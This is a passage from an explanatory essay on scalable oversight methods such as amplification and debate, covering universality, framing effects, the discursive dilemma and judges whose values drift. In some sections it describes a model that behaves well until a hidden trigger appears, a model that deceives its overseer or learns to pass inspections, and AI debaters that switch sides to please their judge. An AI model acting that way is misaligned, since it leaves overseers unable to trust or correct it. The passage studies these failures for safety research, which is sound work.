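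Another repair is meant for cases where the overseer usually misses the problem. *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight* proposes a penalty that grows as the chance of detection shrinks. If copying gains the model one point and a check catches one copied speech in 1,000, a penalty of 2,000 points makes copying lose about one point on average. The check must have some chance of catching every kind of forbidden action, and the designers need a reasonable estimate of that chance. The check must also rarely flag original speeches, since they would receive the same penalty. And the penalty might occur too rarely for the model to learn from it, because 500 copied speeches have about a 61% chance of all escaping detection.

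### Christiano's universality condition

In *Towards formalizing universality*, Paul Christiano proposed that, to be safe from such surprises, an overseer would have to know enough to be universal. Roughly, an overseer is universal if we would always trust its beliefs over those of any simpler computation.

The definition starts with three sets of beliefs. Let 𝔼 be our own expectations, 𝔼¹ the overseer's and 𝔼² those of the model. The overseer's beliefs dominate the model's, from our point of view, if

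𝔼[X | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)] = 𝔼[𝔼¹[X] | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)]

for every bounded quantity X and every suitably simple fact Φ about the two sets of beliefs. In the wedding example, X is 1 if the speech is copied and 0 if it isn't. Suppose we learn that the overseer puts the chance of copying at 5% and the model's internal workings imply 95%. If we would now say anything other than 5%, the overseer's beliefs don't dominate the model's.

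We can learn the overseer's beliefs by asking it, but a model might not report its own. Christiano therefore requires the overseer to dominate every set of beliefs that we could reasonably attribute to the model, including beliefs inferred from its behaviour. The overseer is universal if it can do this for any computation. No fixed overseer could, so he allows a more powerful overseer for a more complex computation.

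The idealised overseer has perfect optimisers to help it, and its power depends only on how complex C is. The practical overseer has imperfect helpers, but it can inspect C itself, for example by examining the model's weights or training data. Christiano doubted that any of the practical schemes he listed would be universal without further mechanisms. Even the idealised schemes might fail if people had to read arbitrarily complex material, which could make them behave badly. He suggested restricting what they read, but that would also exclude knowledge they can use only when they see a larger part of the problem.

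Universality also depends on whose expectations 𝔼 represents. Christiano gives the example of Google engineers who believe their AI serves its users' interests reasonably well. A user with different beliefs might disagree. The engineers could tell the AI to defer to its users in such cases, but they would still rely on their own judgement that deferring is best.

### Questions outside the training set

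If a model agrees with its overseer on all of 10,000 randomly chosen questions, we can be about 95% confident that they disagree on fewer than 0.03% of questions chosen the same way. But if only one question in 100,000 comes from someone who has just lost their home, there is about a 90% chance that the test contained none of these questions. In that case, the model could get a perfect score even if it would answer all of them badly.

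Amplification makes the problem harder because the model has to answer sub-questions as well as users' questions. Christiano and colleagues note that training must cover both. In their experiments, they chose distributions that gave every sub-question a reasonable chance of appearing. For realistic tasks, the designers would have to construct a suitable distribution.

A model could also follow the overseer in training for reasons that stop applying later. For example, a model might behave well unless its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, the number from the discussion of obfuscated arguments. Since nobody knows the factors, no ordinary training question can include them. An overseer who knows everything the model currently knows may still miss this, because the model doesn't need to be planning to misbehave. *Nuances with ascription universality* adds that a search for ways to deceive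 the overseer might happen during training and leave only its results in the weights, like a table of answers. The overseer would then need to understand the whole training process as well as the finished model.

Hubinger describes two safeguards for imitation. In intermittent oversight, the amplified overseer inspects the model each time the training target changes, using tools that reveal the model's internal workings and searching for inputs that make it behave badly. This assumes that the overseer catches deception before the model becomes good at hiding it. Relaxed adversarial training makes the overseer's risk estimate part of the training itself, which can discourage deception from the start. However, the model may learn to pass the inspection without becoming safer.

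Either inspection might be easier if the overseer only had to check that the model is myopic, meaning that it chooses its output by a fixed standard, such as closeness to HCH, and not by the output's consequences. This would work only if the overseer could use the tools to distinguish myopic models from others. All these inspections are for detecting deceptive or catastrophic behaviour, so a model that gives harmless but poor advice to the person who has lost their home could pass them all.

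## Does the answer depend on how a question is worded and divided?

Comparing a trained model with its amplified overseer makes sense only if the overseer has a definite answer. HCH, the idealised tree of assisted humans, can have one for any exact wording of a question. But the user could have worded the same question differently, and the people in the tree could have divided it another way. Experiments on human judgement suggest that either change can reverse the answer.

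### Two descriptions of one programme

The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to imagine a disease that would kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between saving 200 people for certain and a one-in-three chance of saving all 600. In this group, 72% preferred the certain option. A second group of 155 chose between 400 people dying for certain and a one-in-three chance that nobody would die. Only 22% preferred the certain option, although in both groups it meant that 200 people would live and 400 would die.

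Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal among university staff and physicians. Many Labs, a 2014 project that repeated classic psychology experiments with 36 groups of participants, found the shift again at about half its original size. The original explanation is that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from some starting point, and tend to avoid risk when choosing between gains but take risks to avoid losses.

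Anyone who reads both versions can work out that they match, but in a tree there may be no one who sees both. Suppose a health ministry asks which programme to adopt. The person at the top asks one helper to forecast the results and another to say which forecast is better. The second helper sees only the words the first one chose. The ministry will probably get the cautious programme if the forecast is given as 200 people saved, and the risky one if it is given as 400 deaths, even though neither helper has made a factual mistake.

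Taking a vote would make this worse. If three people each choose the certain option with a probability of 72%, independently of one another, a majority chooses it with probability

0.72³ + 3 × 0.72² × 0.28 ≈ 81%.

Under the other wording, the same calculation turns 22% into 12%. Each wording now gives a more predictable answer, and the two answers are further apart.

### Sensible parts, worse whole

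Dividing a decision can do more damage than rewording it. Tversky and Kahneman gave 150 people two choices on the same page. The first was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of gaining $1,000. The second was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Of the 150 people, 73% chose both the sure gain and the risky loss.

Adding the pairs together gives

- sure gain and risky loss: a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760;
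- risky gain and sure loss: a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750.

The second pair is $10 better whatever happens. When another 86 people saw the pairs already added together, all of them chose it. A similar pattern appeared when the researchers used real money. The people in the first group could at least see both choices, and the instructions encouraged them to combine them. Two helpers in a tree, each given only one of the choices, couldn't have combined them.

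Dividing a decision into stages can also change it. In another experiment, players had a 25% chance of reaching a second stage, where they could have $30 for certain or an 80% chance of $45. They had to choose before the game started, and 74% chose the $30. Over the whole game, this was a choice between a 25% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $45. When the researchers described it that way to a different group, only 42% chose the $30. A person in an amplification tree might well pass on only the second stage as a subquestion, because the player has nothing to decide if the game ends at the first.

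### Three judges and a contract

A group can have a problem similar to that of an inconsistent individual, even when every member is consistent. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) uses an example from legal scholarship in which a court must find a defendant liable if, and only if, there was a valid contract and the defendant breached it.

| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
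|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 2 | no | yes | no |
| Judge 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

The defendant is liable if the judges vote on the two premises and draw the conclusion from the results, but not if they vote on liability directly. This is known as the discursive dilemma.

Dividing a question into parts can even reverse a unanimous answer. List and Pettit describe three employees deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. Each will support the purchase only if the danger is serious, the guard works and they can afford the loss. Each employee doubts a different one of these points, so all three oppose the purchase. Yet each point has a two-to-one majority in its favour, so voting point by point would commit them to buying the guard.

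Amplification faces this dilemma if it uses majority votes on sub-questions to catch mistakes. Voting helps only when the helpers' answers vary, and when they vary, voting on the sub-questions can give a different answer from voting on the whole question.

### Could a better voting rule help?

List and Pettit proved that no rule can avoid the problem while meeting three conditions:

- **Universal domain:** the rule accepts every possible combination of individually rational judgements.
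- **Anonymity:** the result stays the same if people swap their sets of judgements.
- **Systematicity:** the group's judgement on a statement depends only on people's judgements on that statement, and in the same way for every statement.

The theorem covers any group of two or more people who judge two separate statements, the claim that both are true, and the claim that they are not both true. No rule that meets the three conditions can guarantee that the group will take a position on every statement, avoid contradicting itself and accept whatever follows from its judgements.

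The court case proves this for three judges. "There was a contract", "there was a breach" and "it was not both" each have exactly two supporters, so anonymity and systematicity require the court to treat all three statements alike. If the court accepts them all, it contradicts itself. If it rejects them all, then because it rejects "not both", it must accept "both", and therefore that there was a contract, which it has rejected. The argument doesn't depend on majority voting, so a different voting rule won't help.

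At least one requirement has to be dropped. One option is to accept a statement only with a very large majority. For the contract case, List and Pettit's formula requires more than two thirds. With three judges, that means all of them must agree, so the court would reach no verdict. Another option is to let one person decide, as the person at the top of a tree can.

A tree that settles sub-questions by vote and derives the main answer from the results gives up systematicity. This is a reasonable choice, but someone still has to decide which statements count as the sub-questions. According to List and Pettit, there is "no independent mark of priority" to settle this. The court could just as well trust its votes on the contract and on liability, and infer that there was no breach.

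The order in which questions are asked can determine the answer, even when that order is arbitrary. List and Pettit imagine a political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September it has to decide whether to cut other spending. A majority opposes those cuts, but the budget has to balance, so the party must make them if it keeps its earlier commitments. If it had voted on the cuts first and taxes second, it would have ruled out the extra defence spending instead. Similarly, a person who reads helpers' replies one at a time, and commits to each before reading the next, could reach different conclusions depending on the order of the replies.

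### What an excerpt leaves out

Ought (2020) tested how well people can judge an argument when each person sees only one step. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false. The expert then supported the claim with smaller claims, and supported those with quotations from the review. A second expert added quotations that counted against each step. Other participants each rated how likely a single step was to be valid, without seeing the review or the rest of the argument. An argument passed only if every step passed.

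The analysis covered 49 arguments and 2,722 ratings. Accuracy was 55% when participants saw only the main claim, 65% when they also saw quotations, and 69% when the argument included smaller claims as well. Calling every claim false would have been 51% accurate. With both quotations and smaller claims, only one of the 25 false claims was wrongly accepted, but only 10 of the 24 true ones were recognised.

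Even these figures overstate accuracy, because the researchers chose the pass marks afterwards to suit the data. With the pass marks set in three other ways, accuracy for the fullest version was 67%, 59% and 55%. Ought also couldn't tell whether the extra layer of claims had made a real difference. Participants often disagreed widely about the same step.

One of the mistakes involved a false claim that a film was about high school activists. The supporting quotations, "rich kids angry at their parents" and "slumming brats", sound like descriptions of teenagers, but the reviewer was mocking immature adults, one of whom was a college graduate. The evidence that they were adults was scattered through the review, so the second expert couldn't fit it into a short quotation.

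Some true claims failed for a similar reason. Another review on Ebert's site describes a woman who gets stuck in traffic behind a truck belching smoke, and then a stranger in a bar spoils the plot of her novel. The paragraph as a whole makes the film sound good, but no single sentence does. Ought expected larger arguments to handle such cases better, though the experiment didn't test this.

Answering sub-questions in isolation also has an advantage, because a language model that can see the whole question may favour one answer from the start and bias each step towards it. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* compared prompting a model to reason step by step before answering, to write and answer sub-questions in one continuous text, and to answer each sub-question in a fresh context, without seeing the others. Dividing the question made the written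 reasoning a better guide to how the model had reached its answer. This helps an overseer check the reasoning, but it doesn't restore information that the sub-questions left out.

The right amount of context probably varies with the task, as the grading experiments by Akinwande and colleagues suggest. Nobody has yet measured how much small changes to the questions people are asked affect the results of debate or amplification. The UK AI Security Institute calls for such experiments in its research agenda *Cognitive Science* and lists them among questions on which it knows of no earlier work.

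### Counting one trial five times

Helpers who work separately can also count the same evidence more than once. Suppose a patient asks whether a treatment works, and five helpers each read a different article. Each reports evidence that favours the treatment by three to one. If the patient's doctor thought the chances were even beforehand, and the articles are independent, the odds become

3⁵ = 243 to 1,

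or a probability of 99.6%. But if all five articles describe the same trial, the odds are only 3 to 1, or 75%. Every helper reported correctly, and the mistake came from the way the person above them combined the reports.

That person could ask each helper which trial the article was about. Other connections are harder to find. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* lists three sources of them: AI systems that share training data and weights make similar errors, human reviewers share biases, and researchers share methods and assumptions. The paper is about evidence that a new AI is safe, but the same connections can affect the evidence behind medical or financial advice.

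Checking for overlaps two at a time may not be enough, because a group of findings can be connected even when no two of them are. Suppose two helpers each toss a fair coin and report the result, and a third reports whether the coins matched. Knowing one report doesn't help us predict either of the others, but we can work out the third from any two. A person who treated them as three separate pieces of evidence would count one too many.

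According to *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, debate treats an argument as a deduction, in which the conclusion follows if every part is true. It therefore has trouble when each part is a probability and the conclusion depends on how the parts are related. A Bayesian belief network could map those relations, but it would include only the ones people had noticed. Relying on a few key studies would leave fewer connections to track, but the user would have to trust whoever picked the studies. The paper also suggests having an AI condense a large body of research into a few new studies, then testing whether another AI can use them to predict the original conclusions. Passing this test would show that the summary was complete, but the original conclusions could still share a mistake.

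### Who chooses the split?

In amplification, the person who receives the question decides how to divide it, whereas in debate the debaters decide. Rohin Shah, commenting on Abram Demski's post *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, explains that the two methods therefore rely on different versions of factored cognition, the idea that people can do difficult thinking by dividing it into small, separate pieces. Amplification needs a strong version, in which a person can find a good way to divide any question they can't answer directly. Debate needs only a weak version, in which a good division exists and the person can check each step of it once somebody else has found it.

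Debate has an advantage here, since checking a division is often much easier than inventing one. But a debater looks for a division that will win. Suppose the three judges from the contract case decide a debate, and Alice may leave the question whole or divide it into premises. If she is defending "liable", she divides it, and a majority accepts both premises. If she is defending "not liable", she leaves it whole, and a majority agrees with her. She wins either way, so the reward doesn't favour either answer. The person in amplification isn't trying to win, but may still choose a poor division through haste or habit.

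Dividing a claim into smaller ones can also hide a gap in the argument. One of Ought's false claims was that a reviewer was glad a film's political message had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The smaller claims were that the reviewer stressed the film's politics and was excited that the film was spreading. Both sound relevant, but the reviewer wanted people to see the film's artistic treatment of history. The participants overlooked the gap, and the second expert couldn't point it out because the rules allowed only quotations and the review contains no sentence about what the argument is missing.

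Judging whether smaller claims support a larger one is difficult even without an opponent. *Enhancing Systematic Decompositional Natural Language Inference* (2024) introduced a clearer procedure for people who label such arguments, and the resulting data was 9% more internally consistent than earlier datasets. A language model trained to apply the new standard also helped an automated reasoning system give more accurate answers and better proofs. Some of the disagreement in these judgments therefore seems to come from unclear instructions, which developers can fix.

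### Letting an opponent object

Ought proposed letting critics explain their objections in their own words. In the Chinese film case, a critic could then have said that the reviewer's excitement was about the art. Demski drops the fixed division altogether. In his version of debate, one of two AIs makes a proposal, and they then take turns objecting to the last statement or conceding. A person judges each objection when it is made, assuming that nobody will refute it. An AI gains one point for an objection that seems decisive and loses two if the other AI then defeats it.

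In his example, someone finds $100 and asks what to do with it. The first AI suggests buying a kitten. The second objects that the person may have to move to a flat that doesn't allow pets, and suggests buying doughnuts for colleagues. The first replies that a friend would take the kitten and that the colleagues are too health-conscious for doughnuts, and the second concedes. Neither AI had to divide the question in advance, and each could raise whatever the other had left out.

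Demski's argument depends on two assumptions: that someone can always explain to a person why a bad option is bad, and that someone can always explain what is wrong with a bad objection. He admits that the first isn't clearly true. The scoring is fragile as well. If an honest objection has a probability p of meeting a dishonest but convincing reply, then ignoring later turns it earns on average

1 − 2p

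points. When p is above one half, the honest AI does better to concede to a falsehood. In the discussion, Shah argued that if every statement has some convincing reply, no scoring rule based on the judge's verdicts can make honesty the only equilibrium. Demski largely accepted this and withdrew his argument that these particular scores were better than ordinary winner-takes-all scoring. He still hoped that honest objections would be easier to find during training.

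An opponent who could object freely would probably have exposed the gap in the Chinese film argument. Objections help less with wording, because the judge still considers one short statement at a time, in words that an interested party has chosen. An opponent could restate 200 lives saved as 400 deaths, but the judge's choice might then depend on which version came last.

### When two divisions disagree

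A more direct remedy is to divide the question in several ways and compare the answers. Doing this at every level greatly increases the number of questions. A tree with three levels of ten sub-questions has 1,000 questions at the bottom, but dividing each question in two ways raises that to 8,000. Designers could limit the increase by doing this only near the top, or only for important decisions.

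What a disagreement means depends on how it arose. With the two money choices, it reveals a mistake, and everyone who saw the combined version agreed on how to fix it. It also reveals a mistake if sorting the medical evidence by article gives 99.6% and sorting it by trial gives 75%, where the second figure is better because it counts each trial once. In cases like these, comparing the answers gives the overseer a better one to train on.

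The disease problem is different, because someone who sees both descriptions learns that they are equivalent but not which programme to choose. The disagreement suggests that the person has no settled view about risking lives, or at least hasn't reached one yet. In the contract case, the disagreement shows that the judges who reject liability do so for incompatible reasons. Giving the user a single confident answer or an average of the answers would hide this.

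It also matters who proposed the second division. If two people who don't care about the result divide a question independently and get different answers, the question probably is sensitive to how people approach it. But a losing debater will look for a division that gives a different answer, so the judge learns very little from the fact that one exists. The judge needs to know what the new division includes that the old one left out. Two divisions that give the same answer can also mislead the judge, since both may rely on the same trial or the same flattering description.

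For the health ministry, the most helpful response may be to describe each programme in terms of both lives saved and deaths, and to say that people's choices often depend on which description they see. The officials could then decide how much risk to accept. But a model learns to respond this way only if the overseer rewards it, and an overseer who has seen only one description has no reason to prefer this response to a firm recommendation.

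## Can debate judge advice, plans and value questions?

The proofs about debate, and most of the experiments, concern questions with one correct answer, even if the judge doesn't know it. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) states the usual assumption that our true preferences form a function that is hard for us to compute but easy for an AI. A function returns one output for each input, but a request for an essay has many good outputs. The best care for an elderly parent depends on the family as well as on the question, and no answer about abortion would satisfy everyone. Debate can still produce a verdict in each of these cases, but the verdicts mean different things.

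### An essay with many good versions

If a student asks for an essay on the causes of the First World War, one about alliances and one about domestic politics could both be excellent. Debaters can't usefully argue about which is correct, so the designers have to give them a different question to debate.

In one format, Alice makes a proposal and Bob critiques it. For example, Alice writes an essay, Bob looks for faults, and Alice wins if the judge still finds the essay good enough. Kenton and colleagues used this format for mathematics and hope to extend it to tasks such as writing and open-ended research. To judge an essay, the judge needs a standard for how good it must be. Bob can always name something the essay leaves out, so a judge who rejects every essay with a valid criticism will reject them all.

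A judge comparing two proposals only has to say which is better, so one will win even if both are poor. The judge's preferences may also be circular. Suppose the judge prefers essay A to B for its evidence, B to C for its style, and C to A for its originality. If Alice writes first, Bob can always write the essay that beats hers. If they write at the same time, the only equilibrium is for each to pick one of the three essays at random. Kenton and colleagues also found that their judge was easier to hack when it compared two solutions.

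The third format is a debate over whether an essay meets stated criteria, such as discussing at least three causes and citing sources from the period. These questions have clearer answers, but whoever writes the criteria has already made most of the judgement about quality. *Debate as Reward* (2026) describes a strict version for research ideas. AI analysts break a reference idea into its methods and argue over whether a new idea matches them, and an evaluator then decides whether to give a reward. The debate reduced the number of undeserved rewards. However, an equally good idea that used different methods would earn nothing, so the system suits tasks where somebody has already written a good answer and wants similar ones.

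Lists also miss requirements that nobody thought to write down. Li and colleagues give the example of an AI doing a social science project. The AI shouldn't calculate hundreds of statistics for different groups and report only the most surprising one, but the person who sets the task may never mention this. A critic who can object to anything could point out this selective reporting, so it makes sense to let Bob raise objections that aren't on the list.

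### A plan with uncertain results

Suppose a charity wants to prevent falls among older people. Plan A would almost certainly prevent 40 falls. Plan B has a 50% chance of preventing 100 and a 50% chance of preventing none, which gives an average of 50. The debaters can argue about these forecasts and the evidence behind them.

The judge has to know how far to trust the forecasts and how much risk the charity should accept. Even if everyone agrees on the numbers, one judge may choose plan B for its higher average and another plan A for its reliability. The winning plan is the one that looked better on the available evidence, given the judge's attitude to risk.

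If the charity chooses plan B and it fails, the verdict wasn't necessarily wrong, since the debaters gave the plan a 50% chance of failing. Researchers would need many plans to check the forecasts. Among 100 plans with a stated 50% chance of success, about 50 should succeed if the forecasts are accurate. The results might take years to arrive, and nobody would see how the rejected plans would have turned out.

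*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, by Irving and Amanda Askell, proposes that an AI facing such uncertainty should choose actions that work however things turn out, or wait while people gather more information. The charity could test plan B in one town first. A comparison between A and B would leave out this option, but a critic who wasn't limited to those two plans could suggest it. Irving and Askell admit that waiting isn't always possible, as when a car's brakes fail. Waiting can also do harm, since people would keep falling while the charity ran its test.

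### Which care arrangement?

In the next case, the best answer depends on what the user wants. A family is arranging care for a mother who lives alone. One arrangement saves £3,000 a year, and the other gives her two more hours of company a week. Debaters can establish both facts with price lists and staff timetables.

Let v be the value, in pounds a year, that the family puts on one weekly hour of company. The second arrangement is better if

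2v > 3,000,

or v > £1,500. That is about £29 for each hour of company, since two hours a week come to 104 hours a year. The price lists and timetables don't reveal v.

Suppose the judge values each weekly hour of company at £1,000. The extra company is then worth £2,000, so the judge chooses the saving. If the family values each weekly hour at £2,500, the extra company is worth £5,000 to them, and following the advice leaves them £2,000 a year worse off by their own standards. This is a judgement gap, which can arise even if both debaters told the truth and the judge understood every fact.

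Using many judges doesn't solve the problem if each applies his or her own values. Suppose 60% of families value a weekly hour above £1,500 but 70% of judges value it below that. If Alice recommends the saving to everyone, she wins 70% of debates. If she recommends what suits each family, she wins only

0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 46%.

Training would therefore teach her to ignore the differences between families.

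In Irving and Askell's version of the holiday debate, the judge is also the traveller, so the judge knows whether a claim like "You prefer too hot to too cold" is true. A paid judge would have to assess that claim about a stranger. Irving and Askell note that any alignment method is also a proposed definition of being aligned. If a paid judge applied their own values, debate would define good care as whatever a well-informed stranger would choose.

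An AI judge may have unusual values too. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) compared how people and language models would choose between transplant patients. The models gave more weight than people did to outcomes such as the years of life gained and the hours a patient would work afterwards, and less to factors such as time on the waiting list. A debate could establish all these facts about two patients and still end differently depending on whether a person or a model judged it.

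Even members of the same family may disagree. If the daughter pays for the care, she is the one who benefits from the saving, while her mother benefits from the company. Irving and Askell mostly discuss aligning AI with one person, because they consider that hard enough already.

### Answers that are easy to defend

Debate may also favour advice that stands up to criticism over advice that suits the person. Suppose the mother dislikes having strangers in the house, and a neighbour's son, whom she has known since he was a child, offers to visit. Bob can ask about the son's training and insurance, and what happens when he leaves for university. An agency has inspection reports and can replace a carer who falls ill. If the judge accepts the agency 80% of the time and the neighbour's son 55% of the time, Alice will learn to recommend agencies, even to families who would be happier with someone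 they already know.

Bob's objections are reasonable, and the family might be grateful for them. But an inspection report is easy to show to a judge, while it is hard to prove that the mother will enjoy someone's visits. Essays have a similar problem, because one with a surprising argument gives Bob more to attack than one that repeats the textbook.

Kenton and colleagues call their protocol conservative because Alice has to produce an answer that is overwhelmingly convincing from the start. This is a sensible demand in mathematics, where a correct solution can usually include its own justification. But a person may have good reasons for preferring one kind of life to another that still sound weak to somebody else.

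### Who should supply the values?

The simplest reply is to let the user judge. The family knows better than anyone what the mother's company is worth to them, though they may know little about care contracts. Elasky and colleagues found that a critic helped only when it had an advantage over the judge that the judge could use. By that reasoning, debate should help the family with the contracts, and much less with the value of v.

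A trained judge could settle the facts while the family supplies v. Irving and Askell warn, however, that facts and values don't separate cleanly. In the care example, if a carer spends the extra hour cleaning the kitchen while the mother watches television, somebody has to decide whether that counts as company. Training also needs many verdicts, and few families have time to judge a debate in the middle of a crisis. Those arranging care for the first time may not yet know what they value.

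Another reply is to debate what the user would endorse, which here means whether this family would choose the second arrangement after thinking it over. The debaters can offer evidence on this because it is a question about the family. If the family already pays a companion £35 an hour at weekends, they seem to value a weekly hour at about £1,820 a year, which is enough to justify the second arrangement.

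This works if the debaters know something about the family. If they don't, the judge will probably go by what most families want. If 70% of similar families would choose the saving, Alice does best by predicting that this one will too, and the other 30% get poor advice. She could ask the family first, but she will learn to do this only if the rules allow it and the judge rewards it.

The model could also present the options and leave the choice to the family. It could explain that the second arrangement costs £3,000 more a year and provides about 104 more hours of company. The extra cost is therefore worthwhile if the family would pay about £29 for each extra hour. This answer is correct whatever v is. Bob can challenge the figures or point out a third arrangement that Alice omitted, and the judge doesn't have to choose between the family's values.

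Presenting options still involves judgement, because Alice decides which options and consequences to mention. A list of options is also usually easy to defend, so a model could learn to offer one too often. Someone who has explained that their mother is lonely and that money isn't a problem has already given enough information for a recommendation. A good critic would object to a list of options in that case, but the objection would succeed only if the judge counted unnecessary neutrality as a fault.

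### When people disagree about right and wrong

The user's values may not settle a moral or political question, because the answer affects other people. Debaters can argue about the effects of a policy, or about whether someone applies a principle consistently. But to choose a side, the judge also has to decide which values should take priority. The judge may have no better claim to decide that than anyone else, in which case winning the debate means only that a debater persuaded this particular judge.

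Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, tested AI debaters on such questions. They collected 300 questions, mostly moral dilemmas, and put each one to four language models several times in different words. They kept the 145 that every model answered consistently. Before some debates, they described the judge to a model as the kind of person who would disagree with it, then let the model choose which side to defend. The models often switched to the side they expected this judge to favour, but rarely switched when they had no description of the judge.

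The actual judge was another AI, Claude 3.5 Haiku, instructed to be objective. The debaters had therefore adapted to values the judge was never given. In training, they could learn the real judge's values from the rewards and adapt to those.

When debaters spoke in turn, the judge favoured the second speaker in five of the six pairings. It also tended to choose the same side of a question whoever was debating. Agreement across repeated debates was 85.9% when debaters spoke in turn and 84.5% when they spoke simultaneously. If these figures are the share of verdicts for the side chosen more often, random verdicts would give about 61% and 58% respectively. Carro and colleagues suggest that the judge's existing beliefs played a large part in its choices.

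Another possible explanation is that some of the questions were easy, such as whether a personal trainer should lie about having qualifications. A judge should give the same answer to those every time. Dropping the questions on which any model's answers varied probably raised the share of easy ones. Without correct answers to compare against, the researchers couldn't tell whether a judge that kept its answer was stubborn or right to do so.

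The rules of a discussion can also change its result. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) had pairs of AI models discuss 1,000 personal disputes from Reddit, chosen because readers disagreed about who was to blame. There was no judge, and the models were told to find the correct verdict. When GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash answered simultaneously in each round, GPT-4.1 changed its first verdict in six disputes and Gemini in 41.2% of them. When the models answered in turn, GPT-4.1 readily conformed to verdicts it had just seen.

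The two models' initial verdicts also differed, with GPT-4.1 siding with the person who posted the story in about 80 to 85% of disputes and Gemini in about half. In the simultaneous format, they still agreed immediately on 53.6% of disputes. They later agreed on another 29.0%, almost always because Gemini switched to GPT-4.1's verdict. On those disputes, someone asking the pair for advice would nearly always have received the verdict of the model that was less likely to change its answer.

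Researchers can still test for some errors without knowing the right answer. Irving and Askell suggest running debates about whether to interview a job applicant and changing only the name on the CV. People can agree that the name shouldn't matter without knowing whether the applicant deserves an interview. Irving and Askell expect debate to amplify the judge's existing tendencies, so it might remove prejudice in a judge who is willing to notice it but strengthen it in one who isn't.

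### Answers that both sides can accept

Some evidence suggests that people like to see the options on political questions. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, asked 7,434 people in the United States to rate AI answers on 20 issues, including abortion and gun control. They define a neutral answer in two steps. First, they discard any answer if another would please one side more without pleasing the other less. Then they choose the remaining answer with the smallest difference in approval between the two sides.

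Suppose three answers receive these approval scores, where 1 is the highest possible.

| Answer | Supporters of the policy | Opponents of the policy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argues for the policy | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Explains both sides | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Declines to answer | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

Declining to answer treats the sides equally, but the rule discards that option because both sides prefer the explanation. The explanation then wins because it treats the sides more equally than the one-sided answer does.

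In the study, the answers that were most often neutral gave a short paragraph to each side and ended by acknowledging the trade-offs. The two sides' approval of these answers differed by less than 5% on average. People approved of them less than of answers that argued for their own side, but by under 10% on average. Debaters could therefore argue about whether an answer presents each view in a form that its supporters would accept, and developers could check the verdicts with a survey. However, the survey would measure approval, which has the same weaknesses as any other rating. The study also used issues that depend on values, and on a factual question, an answer that both sides like could be false.

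Developers could also avoid using debate for value questions. Irving and Askell write that "our most powerful intervention is to give up", meaning that an AI shouldn't pretend to answer questions people can't judge. Buhl and colleagues similarly limit their safety case to conceptual and empirical questions about AI research. Their argument depends on human judgements that reliably reward correct answers, and they expect people to have less systematic bias on these questions.

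This is a sensible limit for a safety case, but it may be hard to enforce. The AI's tasks include helping to set priorities for research, which is difficult without some view about what matters. An assistant for the public would have even more trouble recognising the excluded questions. For example, the care question depends on what the company is worth as well as on prices, which is easy to miss.

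### Resolving a disagreement together

If a dispute comes down to values, finding the exact point of disagreement may be more useful than picking a winner. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for this, built from techniques that human mediators use. Two AI consultants who disagree look for the crux, the particular claim or step behind their disagreement. After each exchange, either can keep its answer or adopt the other's. They stop when they agree or after five rounds, and a weaker AI then gives the final answer.

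The researchers tested collaboration on difficult academic questions that one consultant had answered correctly and the other incorrectly. The judge was right 62.1% of the time on average after collaboration, compared with 49.2% after a debate and 57.0% after reading separate arguments from the two consultants. But a judge who knew which consultant was stronger and always trusted it would have been right 64.6% of the time. With more capable judges, debate did slightly better than collaboration.

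The consultants agreed in at least 96% of cases, and in one check the judge accepted 605 of their 607 joint answers. Most of the errors must therefore have come from what Jiang and colleagues call agreement traps, in which both consultants settle on the wrong answer. The method assumes that the consultants are honest, and the researchers didn't use it to train models. If training rewarded agreement, the models might learn to agree quickly whether or not they had resolved their differences.

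All these questions had known answers, so the results don't show that the method would work for advice. In the care example, the crux is the value of v. Two AIs could agree that a weekly hour of company is worth £1,200, and the family would still have no reason to accept that figure.

*Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?* (2026) describes a prototype, CONSIDER, that lets users answer such questions themselves. It summarises the user's values, asks the user to confirm the summary, and then argues from an opposing set of values. This is meant to help users understand their own position and see whether the disagreement is about facts or about which values should come first. The family could begin such a conversation by discussing why the extra two hours matter. They might realise that they were really worried about their mother falling when nobody was there, in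 which case an alarm might help more than either arrangement.

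## Do the arguments change the judge?

People who regularly judge debates would read thousands of arguments designed to win their verdicts. Some of those arguments may change how they decide later cases. Because their verdicts set the training target, the target would then change too, even if nothing had changed for the users.

### How the target moves

Call the judges in a given month Jₜ and the transcripts they read that month Tₜ. The next month's judges are

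Jₜ₊₁ = F(Jₜ, Tₜ),

where F is the effect that the transcripts have on them. The transcripts also depend on the judges, since training has taught the debaters what these particular people find convincing.

In the care example, suppose answer A is two more hours of company a week and answer B is saving £3,000 a year. Of 100 judges, 60 favour A. If one judge chosen at random decides each debate, recommending A wins 60% of the time. After months of debates, only 45 judges favour A, so training now rewards recommending B. A shift of eleven judges would have been enough. The families' interests haven't changed, so if one answer really is better for a family, training rewarded the wrong one either before the switch or after it.

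A slow drift is enough to cause this. Suppose that each month 5% of the judges who favour A switch to B, perhaps because savings are easier to demonstrate than companionship, and 2% of those who favour B switch to A. The number who favour A then follows

aₜ₊₁ = 0.95aₜ + 0.02(100 − aₜ).

It drops below 50 in the sixth month, reaches about 45 after nine months and eventually settles near 29. This end point depends only on the two switching rates, so it would be the same if all 100 judges had favoured A at first.

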